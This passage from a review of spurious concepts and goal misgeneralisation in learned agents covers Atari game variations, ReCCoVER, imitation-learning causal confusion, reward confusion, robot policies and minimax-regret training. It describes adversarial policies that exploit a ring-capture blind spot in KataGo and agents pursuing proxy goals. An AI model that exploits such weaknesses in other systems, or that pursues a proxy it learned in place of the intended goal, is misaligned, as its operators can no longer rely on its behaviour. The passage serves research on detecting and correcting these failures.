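The agents are robust to colour changes because their representation leaves out colour, so changing it can't affect the policy's choices. This robustness doesn't show that the agents learned better relations between the objects, and their failures on altered gameplay suggest that they often didn't.

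### What a lower score can mean

Two versions of Freeway show how hard it is to tell from a drop in score what caused it. Both stop all the cars, but they appear to leave them in different places. The PPO agents scored 39 in the first version, better than in normal traffic, and 8 in the second. IMPALA scored 11 in the first and 35 in the second. Testing on only one version would have been misleading about which agent could handle stopped cars.

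The scores also don't show which cue an agent used. It may have learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which works when cars always move but leaves it waiting forever beside a stopped one. That rule would be too narrow, but it would still be based on the right objects.

An agent may also fail on an altered game because it doesn't recognise the changed objects. The PPO agents in this study received greyscale images, in which a newly red object may be harder to distinguish from its surroundings, while people saw the colours. A boxing agent might have learned the right relation between the two fighters but identify its own character by brightness. If it then failed after a colour change, that would show that its object recognition is fragile, not that it had learned the wrong concept.

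Sometimes the change removes the agent's source of reward. In Kangaroo, agents had learned to punch monkeys because the game awards points for it. Without the monkeys, the PPO agents' score fell from 13,525 to 0, while people, who could now reach the joey safely, improved from 460 to 2,431. A misspecified reward is enough to explain the agents' failure, without a spurious concept. The drop in Seaquest may have a similar explanation, since removing the enemies also removes the points for shooting them.

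A game that is easy for people can also be hard to learn by trial and error. *HackAtari* tested this by training new PPO agents directly on some simplified versions. These agents still scored 0 in Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, where people scored 12,200, and in Donkey Kong without barrels, where people scored 50,000. The failure of PPO agents trained on the original games is therefore not strong evidence of a shortcut in these two cases.

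The result was different in Frostbite. PPO agents that trained with moving ice scored 265 when the ice was still, but those that trained with still ice scored 991. In Ms. Pac-Man's new maze, agents that trained in the original maze scored 456, and those that trained in the new one scored 2,228. These comparisons show that PPO could learn the altered games, but they don't identify what the original agents had learned.

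### What people bring to the test

People know before they start that a stopped car is safe to walk around and that a red boxing glove works like a white one. They also received written instructions. The page that introduced Freeway described the aim, the controls and even the modification, which was that all the cars were stopped. The agents had to learn everything from pixels and reward.

People could also keep learning while they played the altered version, whereas the agents' networks stayed fixed. The participants all played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. Half of them could have played the versions in the opposite order to check this. Retraining the agents briefly would show whether they had the wrong concept or were merely slow to adapt.

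These differences weaken Blüml and colleagues' comparison between human and machine intelligence. They matter less if the human scores are used only to show that a variation is playable and no harder than the original. Even then, some results are uncertain, because there were as few as eight players per game. In Amidar, for example, the average human score rose from 115 (95% confidence interval 46 to 220) to 360 (52 to 930).

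### The variations that give the clearest evidence

A useful variation of a game breaks one suspected correlation while preserving the objects' appearance and the source of reward. The same kind of agent should also be able to learn it. Pong with a lazy opponent meets these conditions. PPO agents trained on this version learned it well, scoring about 18, which is close to the maximum.

The one-pixel shift in Space Invaders also avoids most of the objections. It hardly changes the image, removes no rewards, and doesn't make the game noticeably harder. Yet DQN agents' scores fell from 4,173 to 1,314, while PPO agents' scores rose slightly, from 1,406 to 1,533. Both played the same game, so the DQN agents' loss must have come from how they played. The DQN scores varied widely, and their 95% confidence intervals nearly overlapped. The drop was clear after a three-pixel shift, when the DQN agents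 scored only 475.

This shows that DQN agents depended on exact positions. They may have been aiming by the shields, replaying moves that worked only with the original layout, or failing for another reason. Moving the aliens and shields separately could help distinguish these explanations.

Colour changes provide weaker evidence of a wrong concept, as do variations that remove the agent's source of points. Researchers learn more from all of these tests when they watch the agent as well as record its score, because an agent can score zero either by skilfully pursuing the wrong target, as in CoinRun, or because it is helpless.

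### Testing the decisions that matter most

Someone has to think of a variation before HackAtari can test it. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, proposed a more systematic method for agents whose observations consist of named features, such as the taxi's position or the colour of a traffic light. It looks for spurious correlations at critical moments and checks whether each altered situation is still solvable:

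1. Find the critical states. These are states where the expected future reward $V(s)$ is at least as high as in any state the agent can reach in one step. They often come just before a large reward, such as when a taxi is about to drop off its passenger.
2. Train one network to act as many policies, each using a different subset of the features. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm picks a subset at random and hides the other features. The network also receives a list of which features are visible.
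3. Create altered situations by setting one feature of a critical state to a new value. This can break its correlation with the other features.
4. Keep only unusual situations. If the agent has visited a state $n$ times, its novelty is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1 if $n$ is zero. Gajcin and Dusparic required a novelty above 0.9, which rules out any state visited more than once, since $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$.
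5. Run the original agent and each feature-subset policy for a few steps in each altered situation.
6. Flag the state if the original agent does much worse than one of the other policies. The successful policy's features then suggest what the agent should have used.

In many altered games, it is unclear whether the task is still possible, and the comparison in the last step helps to check this. If every policy fails, the intervention may have made the task impossible. If a policy that ignores one feature succeeds, the task was still possible, and the original agent's reliance on that feature is a plausible cause of its failure.

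Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on a taxi that had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination on a 5 by 5 grid. They added a description of the passenger that usually predicted the destination. One agent had learned to rely on the description instead of the destination. They used the method to examine 16 critical states, averaging 8.81 altered situations each, and it flagged four. In all four, the taxi had reached one of the possible destinations and was about to drop off the passenger. It flagged none of the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter.

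In the other test, a car had to obey a traffic light while following another car. An agent that copied the car in front could drive well as long as that car obeyed the light. The method flagged the situation where the light was red but the car in front kept going. A policy that ignored the other car's action stopped correctly.

The same feature can be useful in one state and misleading in another. At a green light, the agent needs to know whether the car in front has moved, or it may crash. At a red light, it should stop regardless of what that car does. So a single list of forbidden features for the whole task would be too crude.

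These tests were easier than finding an unknown error would be. The researchers deliberately created the confused agents by randomising the destination or traffic light during training, which made those features useless. They also chose only four feature subsets for the taxi and three for the car. Five features have $2^5 = 32$ possible subsets, and the number doubles with each extra feature. People still had to work out which other states shared the problem, and an error outside the critical states could go unnoticed.

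### The blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A program can play far better than people and still have a weakness that ordinary games almost never expose. In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves.

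In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for weaknesses in the Go AI KataGo by training an opponent against a frozen copy of it. The opponent learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the opponent first builds a small group that KataGo surrounds. The opponent then surrounds KataGo's stones, which now form a ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger, and the opponent captures the stones.

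This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for it to play much better than the best people. The opponent won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won 72% of 50 games at ten million positions per move. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

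Amateurs could beat the opponent at Go, but it beat KataGo by exploiting a particular mistake. A Go expert on the research team learned to exploit the same mistake by studying the opponent's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. In many positions, breaking the ring removes KataGo's misjudgement, even when the inner group remains surrounded. This is stronger evidence about the cause than a drop in score, because breaking the ring changes very little else.

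### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. The original opponent soon stopped winning, taking none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the updated KataGo, the opponent won again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training the opponent to beat the improved KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table includes the earlier result for comparison, and all the attacks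 listed use rings.

| Program | Positions examined per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. A separate opponent beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. The program also learned to win more than 95% of its games against each opponent it had trained against. But small changes in the ring, which people hardly notice, were enough to defeat it again. No later defence appears to have eliminated the weakness.

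KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails for larger groups. For example, a network might add up the empty points next to a group by passing counts from stone to stone. This works for a branching chain, but it could count the same points repeatedly around a ring. Large vulnerable rings are very rare in ordinary games, so training would do little to correct the error.

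The vision transformer also failed, so the weakness isn't specific to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits a mistake they all share.

### A wrong concept, but probably not a wrong goal

When KataGo faces a ring, it still seems to play for a win but badly misjudges its chances. This is a narrow capability failure, in which KataGo loses the ability to judge whether one kind of group is safe, so goal misgeneralisation is a poor description of it.

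The best explanation is probably that the programs learned a wrong concept of safety that agrees with the right one in almost every training game. If so, this is internalised misalignment of the spurious-cue kind, although nobody has established exactly what KataGo computes. Tseng and colleagues suggest instead that the programs fail to represent rings at all, which would mean the concept is missing rather than wrong. But the activations in layer 26 vary with whether the ring is closed, so the network may encode the difference but use it wrongly.

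## Cases in driving, robot control and tool use

Most of the agents in the previous sections learned from reward, but the best-known cases in driving and robot control come from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. These cases include the dashboard-light example, the copycat problem and the robots that ignore their instructions. The main reinforcement learning cases are simulated robots that maximised a reward learned from preferences, and a language model that learned when to search the web. All of these are laboratory demonstrations, some with physical robots, and none comes from a deployed system.

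In both imitation learning and reinforcement learning, a cue that always accompanies the right action predicts it as well as the real reason does. But an imitator learns only from situations the expert got into, while a reinforcement learning agent acts for itself during training. If it braked only when its brake light was already on, it would crash, lose reward and have to learn something else.

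Letting an agent act for itself doesn't help if its actions can't break the correlation, as with the position of the coin in CoinRun. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that usually meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Daylight will keep predicting traffic however the car drives, until something outside its control changes.

### More information, worse driving

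The usual sign of causal confusion is that extra information makes a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study by Dequan Wang and others, in which networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network also received the car's recent path.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
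| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with the extra information predicted the recorded driving better but drove only about half as far. The difference in collisions is less certain because the figures varied widely. The results fit causal confusion, since the path reveals what the driver has just been doing. However, nobody altered the path to check whether the network relied on it.

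De Haan and colleagues ran their more controlled test, which added the previous action to the input, in the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Agents trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations. All the imitators had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as the others, or never reached it.

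To correct this, the researchers trained a single network to act as many policies, as Gajcin and Dusparic later did for their taxi:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

Here $X$ is a list of $n$ inputs, and $G$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and blanks out the rest. The Pong policy had 30 inputs, which gives $2^{30}$ subsets, or about a billion, so testing them all was impossible. The researchers instead gave each input a weight, $w_i$, and searched as follows:

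1. Choose a subset at random, with probability proportional to $e^{w \cdot G}$, so that inputs with higher weights are more likely to be included.
2. Let the corresponding policy act for one episode and record its total reward.
3. Refit the weights to all the rewards so far by linear regression, and repeat.

De Haan and colleagues' targeted intervention gives a low weight to inputs that lower the reward when the policy uses them. In MountainCar and Hopper, it recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes and identified the right inputs. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched policies trained on the unaltered screen. Asking an expert what to do in states where the policies disagreed also helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but not in the Atari games.

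The method needs inputs that each represent a separate property. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs mathematically, the score after targeted intervention fell from −137 to −145, or from −140 to −165 with expert advice. They tested the method only on tasks where they had added the misleading input themselves.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximise a reward inferred from demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues found no significant difference in GAIL's training with and without the previous action as an input. But *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) reports that adding it reduced GAIL's average reward from 3,506 to 579 in Hopper and from 3,847 to 2,052 in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot.

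The two results may be compatible. Qi and colleagues classify their experiment as a test under conditions that differ from training, while de Haan and colleagues measured reward during training. An agent that learns from its own actions can learn to cope with a misleading input, but only when the input behaves in ways the agent has already experienced.

### The copycat problem

A common form of causal confusion arises because experts rarely change their actions from one moment to the next. Suppose a recording contains 100 frames of a car waiting at a red light and then driving off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is right in 98 of the 99 frames after the first, but it would never set off if it were driving the car itself.

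Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem. They propose that it arises when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily infer the previous action from its recent observations. Two successive camera images may be enough, because they show how the car has moved.

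They tested this on six simulated control tasks, giving the policies the positions of a robot's joints but not their speeds. A policy therefore needed at least two successive observations to tell how the robot was moving. To detect copying, they trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for its imitator. The imitator was also more predictable than the expert in the other five tasks.

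Predictability alone doesn't prove copying, since a robot that has fallen over may also move predictably. But the robots' behaviour suggested copying. The Walker2d robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some robots in HalfCheetah, a running task, never started moving.

Wen and colleagues corrected the problem with an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the policy's internal summary $e_t$ of its observations. The policy learns to imitate the expert while making the adversary fail. Removing all information about the previous action would be counterproductive, because the next action is usually almost the same. The researchers therefore also gave the adversary the correct next action $a_t$, so that the policy is trained to increase

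$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t),$$

the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the next action is known. Hiding information that the two actions share doesn't increase this quantity, so the policy can keep it. The full method also penalises the policy for passing on unnecessary information of any kind.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, corrected | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
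| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

In the table, a second observation usually raised the average reward even without the correction. Causal confusion can therefore be present even when extra information improves a policy, if the improvement is smaller than it should be. The correction also made actions less predictable in all six tasks, which is further evidence that copying was part of the problem. On Humanoid, the corrected policy still scored far below the expert, so copying can't explain the whole gap.

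In Hopper, the adversary alone more than doubled the reward, from 293 to 683, although the policy's error in predicting the expert's actions grew about tenfold. Choosing between the two policies by their accuracy on recorded demonstrations would therefore have favoured the worse one. The method did not yet significantly improve policies that learned from images.

### When the learned reward contains the error

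It is often easier for people to compare two attempts at a task than to write a reward for it. In preference-based reward learning, a network learns a reward $r$ from such comparisons, and an agent then learns to maximise it. The probability that someone prefers attempt $B$ to attempt $A$ is

$$P(B \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}},$$

and training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

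In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward, so the preferences were correct.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
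|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. Let $d$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth. A good reward would include something like $-|d|$, which is highest when the spoon reaches the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like $-d$. The two terms are equal when the spoon is in front of the mouth, as it was in most of the training examples. But if the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, $-|d|$ is −10 while $-d$ is +10, so the robot received a higher reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them.

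The error was already in the learned reward before the policy was trained. The feeding policy scored 277 on the learned reward, compared with 124 for a policy trained on the true reward, so the reinforcement learning had worked. As in Kangaroo, the policy was trained on a misspecified reward, but here a network had learned a spurious concept from correct preferences, rather than a person writing the wrong reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* calls this error reward confusion.

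Reinforcement learning then makes the error worse by leading the agent into situations where the correlation breaks. In CoinRun, the researchers had to break it themselves by moving the coin away from the end of the level. In the reaching task, a slight correlation between speed and reward in the reward network's training examples was enough to make the agent fold its arm and spin very fast, a state that hardly appeared in those examples.

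Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the input that the reward network had used incorrectly, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was relevant. Removing relevant inputs was also harmful. When the reward network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. With the true reward, a policy succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food either.

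Accuracy on new comparisons was a poor predictor of these failures. Tien and colleagues found that some reward networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

### A language model that searches when it should calculate

In *Spurious Tool Use*, reinforcement learning itself produced the dependence on a spurious cue. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics questions. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In each training run, all the factual questions carried one of three cues: a label resembling a web-index entry, a "reference" tag, or an instruction to put the answer between answer tags. The mathematics questions had no cue.

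Work on spurious correlations often uses the worst-group gap,

$$\Delta_{\text{spurious}} = R_{\max} - R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the average error and $R_{\max}$ is the error in the worst group of examples, such as mathematics questions with the cue. If the average error is 10% and the worst group's is 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The paper starts from this framework, but the gap can miss unnecessary searches, because an agent may ignore the search results and still answer correctly. Its main measure is therefore how much more often the agent searches when the same question carries the cue.

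The table shows how often the trained agents searched when answering mathematics questions. The training questions came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of problems.

| Cue used in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

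Adding a cue at test time never increased searches by more than 1.8 percentage points in agents trained without one. The web-index label increased searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points but reduced accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so someone who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed. The answer tags reduced GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

In the reverse experiment, the mathematics questions carried cues associated with code, such as the header of a Python notebook, but this did little to make the agent run Python on factual questions. The researchers think this is because an agent links a cue to a tool only if it has learned to use the tool well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

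The researchers then swapped the cues. Code-related cues on the factual questions increased searches on mathematics by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning also seems to matter. Search-related cues on the mathematics questions had no meaningful effect. The role of competence is less certain, because the experiment compared only one task the agent learned with one it didn't, and the two tasks also differed in subject and tool. The researchers trained only one agent per condition.

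The effect also depended on how strongly the cue was correlated with search questions. With the answer tags as the cue, searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when every training question with the cue was a search question, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. In CoinRun, a few exceptions helped a great deal, but here the effect was still clear when 20% of the questions with the cue were exceptions.

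To correct the behaviour, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary. The agent lost 0.5 for every unnecessary call:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls}).$$

Under the penalty, a correct answer after two pointless searches earned no reward. Searches on mathematics questions fell to at most 0.3%, with or without the cue, and overall accuracy did not fall. The reported results cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches on factual questions.

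### Robots that do a different task from the one requested

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually start from a model trained on images and text, then learn from demonstrations. If each scene in the demonstrations appears with only one task, the robot can succeed without using the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

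Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace the problem to how researchers collect robot data. Large collections combine many smaller datasets, each recorded in a few places with a few tasks. Let $u$ be what matters for the task, such as the instruction, and $v$ something irrelevant, such as the camera angle. For two equally large datasets that share no values of $u$ or $v$, and in which the two are independent, the correlation in the combined data is

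$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of $u$ and $v$ within each dataset, measured in bits. If each dataset has one task and one camera angle, $C = 0$ and the correlation is 1, so the angle reveals the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, $C = 8$ and the correlation falls to a third. But variety helps only if it is independent of the task. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, one policy's success rate under new combinations fell to zero.

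Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy $\pi_0$ on a physical arm, using one camera angle for one object and a second angle for another. When they switched the angles, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the task paired with that angle in training. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both angles, it succeeded 75% of the time and no longer followed the angle. They caution that longer deployments might reveal new shortcuts.

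Policies trained on the same data can differ greatly in how much they rely on such cues. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several policies on two simulated tasks filmed from different angles and then swapped the angles. They also tried a correction called task scrubbing, which uses an adversary, as Wen and colleagues' method does. In task scrubbing, the adversary tries to identify the task from the policy's representation of the images.

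| Policy | Did the task suggested by the angle | Did the requested task | After scrubbing: suggested task | After scrubbing: requested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100% | 0% | 28% | 28% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 73% |

SmolVLA never followed the angle, but it also rarely did the requested task, so a policy can avoid the shortcut without following instructions. The result for $\pi_{0.5}$ is an average of three training runs. In one of them, scrubbing failed and the policy still followed the angle about 90% of the time.

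Gerigk and colleagues also tested a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. When the cup's colour correlated with the correct side during training, a variant of SmolVLA followed the colour in 17.5% of the mismatched trials. When a blue towel in the background also correlated with the side, it followed the colour and towel in every mismatched trial. After scrubbing, it placed the cup correctly in all mismatched trials, though the researchers trained only one policy per condition.

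These robots still move and grasp competently, so their behaviour resembles the pursuit of a spurious target. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked physical robots for a different object from the one that usually went with the scene. The policy $\pi_{0.5}$ picked up the usual object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. For another policy, GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. Linear probes could identify the requested object from the policies' activations, but this information rarely determined the action. Instead, the scene acted as a spurious cue for which object to pick up. A single policy can therefore have both kinds of error.

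In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually appeared with a white background. Against that background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the top book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations.

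An instruction can also become a spurious cue for where an object was during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved the requested object and found that five of six policies almost always reached for its training location. When they left the scene unchanged and requested a different object, three policies went to the scene's usual target. The other three, including $\pi_{0.5}$, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes.

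This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that $\pi_{0.5}$ usually takes the scene's original object. Differences in training might account for the conflict. The two explanations can also predict the same movement, if the original object is where the requested object was in its own training scenes.

Zhang and colleagues next blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movements of $\pi_{0.5}$. One goes through the representation of the image, where the policy can locate the named object, and the other goes directly from the instruction to the action. When objects had been moved, the policy reached the right one in 29 of 200 trials with both routes open. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route increased it to 64. When the object was in its usual place, the policy still reached it in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked.

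The policy was therefore using the object's real position, but the remembered place usually overrode it. The researchers used this to correct the policy without retraining. If $v$ is the policy's prediction at each step in generating a movement, they replaced it with

$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d,$$

where $v_g$ and $v_d$ are the changes in $v$ due to the image route and the direct route, and $a$ and $b$ set how much to strengthen the first and weaken the second. On a larger set of tests with moved objects, this increased the share of trials in which the robot reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%.

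## Ways to prevent or correct a spurious concept

Many corrections work only once someone has identified the spurious concept. Delfosse and colleagues could remove the opponent from their Pong agent's inputs because they had discovered that the agent relied on it. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of CoinRun training levels because they already suspected that its position mattered. Newer methods try to work without this knowledge. Some change the situations an agent trains on, its training objective or how it represents its observations, and others let a trained agent ask for help.

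### Training on levels with high regret

Levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy may be too rare to affect ordinary training, which optimises average return. Suppose the goal and the proxy require different behaviour in only 1% of levels, and a perfect agent scores 1 in every level. An agent that pursues the proxy scores 1 in 99% of levels and 0 in the rest, so its average is only 0.01 below the perfect agent's. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it can end with any policy within 0.02 of the best average, it may produce this agent.

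*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a different objective, based on regret. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

The proxy-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in most levels, but its worst-case regret is 1, the highest possible value.

Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. A program called the adversary picks training levels to try to make the agent's regret as high as possible. If a mouse goes to the corner of a maze and ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the mouse's regret by moving the cheese away from the corner. The mouse then trains on such levels until it learns to look for the cheese. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020)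 introduced this kind of training, which researchers at first used mainly to make agents learn faster and cope with harder levels.

The 2025 paper proves two results about it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels, and $\beta$ the larger share of deployment levels, in which some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than $C$ of the achievable return. In all the other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*$ is the best achievable average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and satisfies

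$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi) \ge V^*_{\text{train}} - \varepsilon, \qquad V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) < V^*_{\text{deploy}} - \beta C.$$

Ordinary training with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ could therefore accept a policy that does badly after deployment. By contrast, every policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum satisfies

$$V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) \ge V^*_{\text{deploy}} - \varepsilon.$$

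In the example above, suppose 90% of deployment levels separate the goal from the proxy. The proxy-seeking agent then averages 0.1, while any policy that minimax regret training accepts with a tolerance of 0.02 averages at least 0.98.

The proof of the second result is short. An agent that observes the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, so its average regret is also at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after deployment.

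The guarantee has demanding conditions. The adversary must be able to choose the kinds of level the agent will meet later, the reward must be correct in those levels, and training must find a policy with nearly the lowest worst-case regret. The first result shows only that ordinary training could accept a proxy-seeking policy, not that it will.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't observe everything relevant. Suppose two levels look identical, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the agent can open only one door. The best it can do is guess, which gives a regret of 0.5. An agent with a regret of 0.5 in some different level still has the lowest possible worst-case regret, so improving there would not lower its worst-case regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this problem regret stagnation.

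The researchers also tried training on the levels where the agent's return was lowest, but the adversary chose impossible levels. In one game, the agent couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels that the adversary stored, and the trained agents did badly even in ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when no policy could do better.

### Results in three maze games

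The researchers tested regret-based training in three games on a 13 by 13 grid. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and reaching either the cheese or the dish ended the episode. The third was a version of the keys and chests game. Its ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the levels that distinguished the intended goal from the spurious one had 10 keys and 3 chests.

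The baseline was domain randomisation, which draws training levels at random from a fixed mix. One regret-based method stored 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and replayed them. Another, ACCEL, also slightly edited the stored levels to create similar ones.

Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy unless about 10% of the training levels separated it from the goal, though about 1% was enough in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels separated the two, and some needed fewer. The most advanced version of ACCEL did well in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

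That version used information that designers normally lack, because calculating regret requires the best achievable return in each level. The researchers calculated this exactly by solving each level with an algorithm. Their more practical estimate used the highest return that the agent had ever achieved in the level. In the keys and chests game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Agents rarely scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was probably too low there, and the adversary neglected the levels that mattered.

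Another way to choose levels is by learnability, which can be calculated without knowing the best possible return. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) gives the formula $p(1-p)$ for tasks that end in success or failure, where $p$ is how often the agent succeeds. But if the agent never reaches the moved cheese, $p = 0$ and the level scores 0, the same as a level the agent has mastered. Choosing levels this way could therefore leave out those that give the clearest evidence of a wrong goal, unless the agent sometimes succeeds by accident.

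Even with the better methods, some agents that otherwise did well failed at particular places when the researchers moved the cheese to 122 different places in one maze. The regret-based methods also could not correct the proxy if no training levels separated it from the goal. The exception was ACCEL, which could succeed if the researchers allowed its edits to create such levels. Designers therefore have to let the position of the cheese vary, but they don't have to know in advance that the agent will head for the corner.

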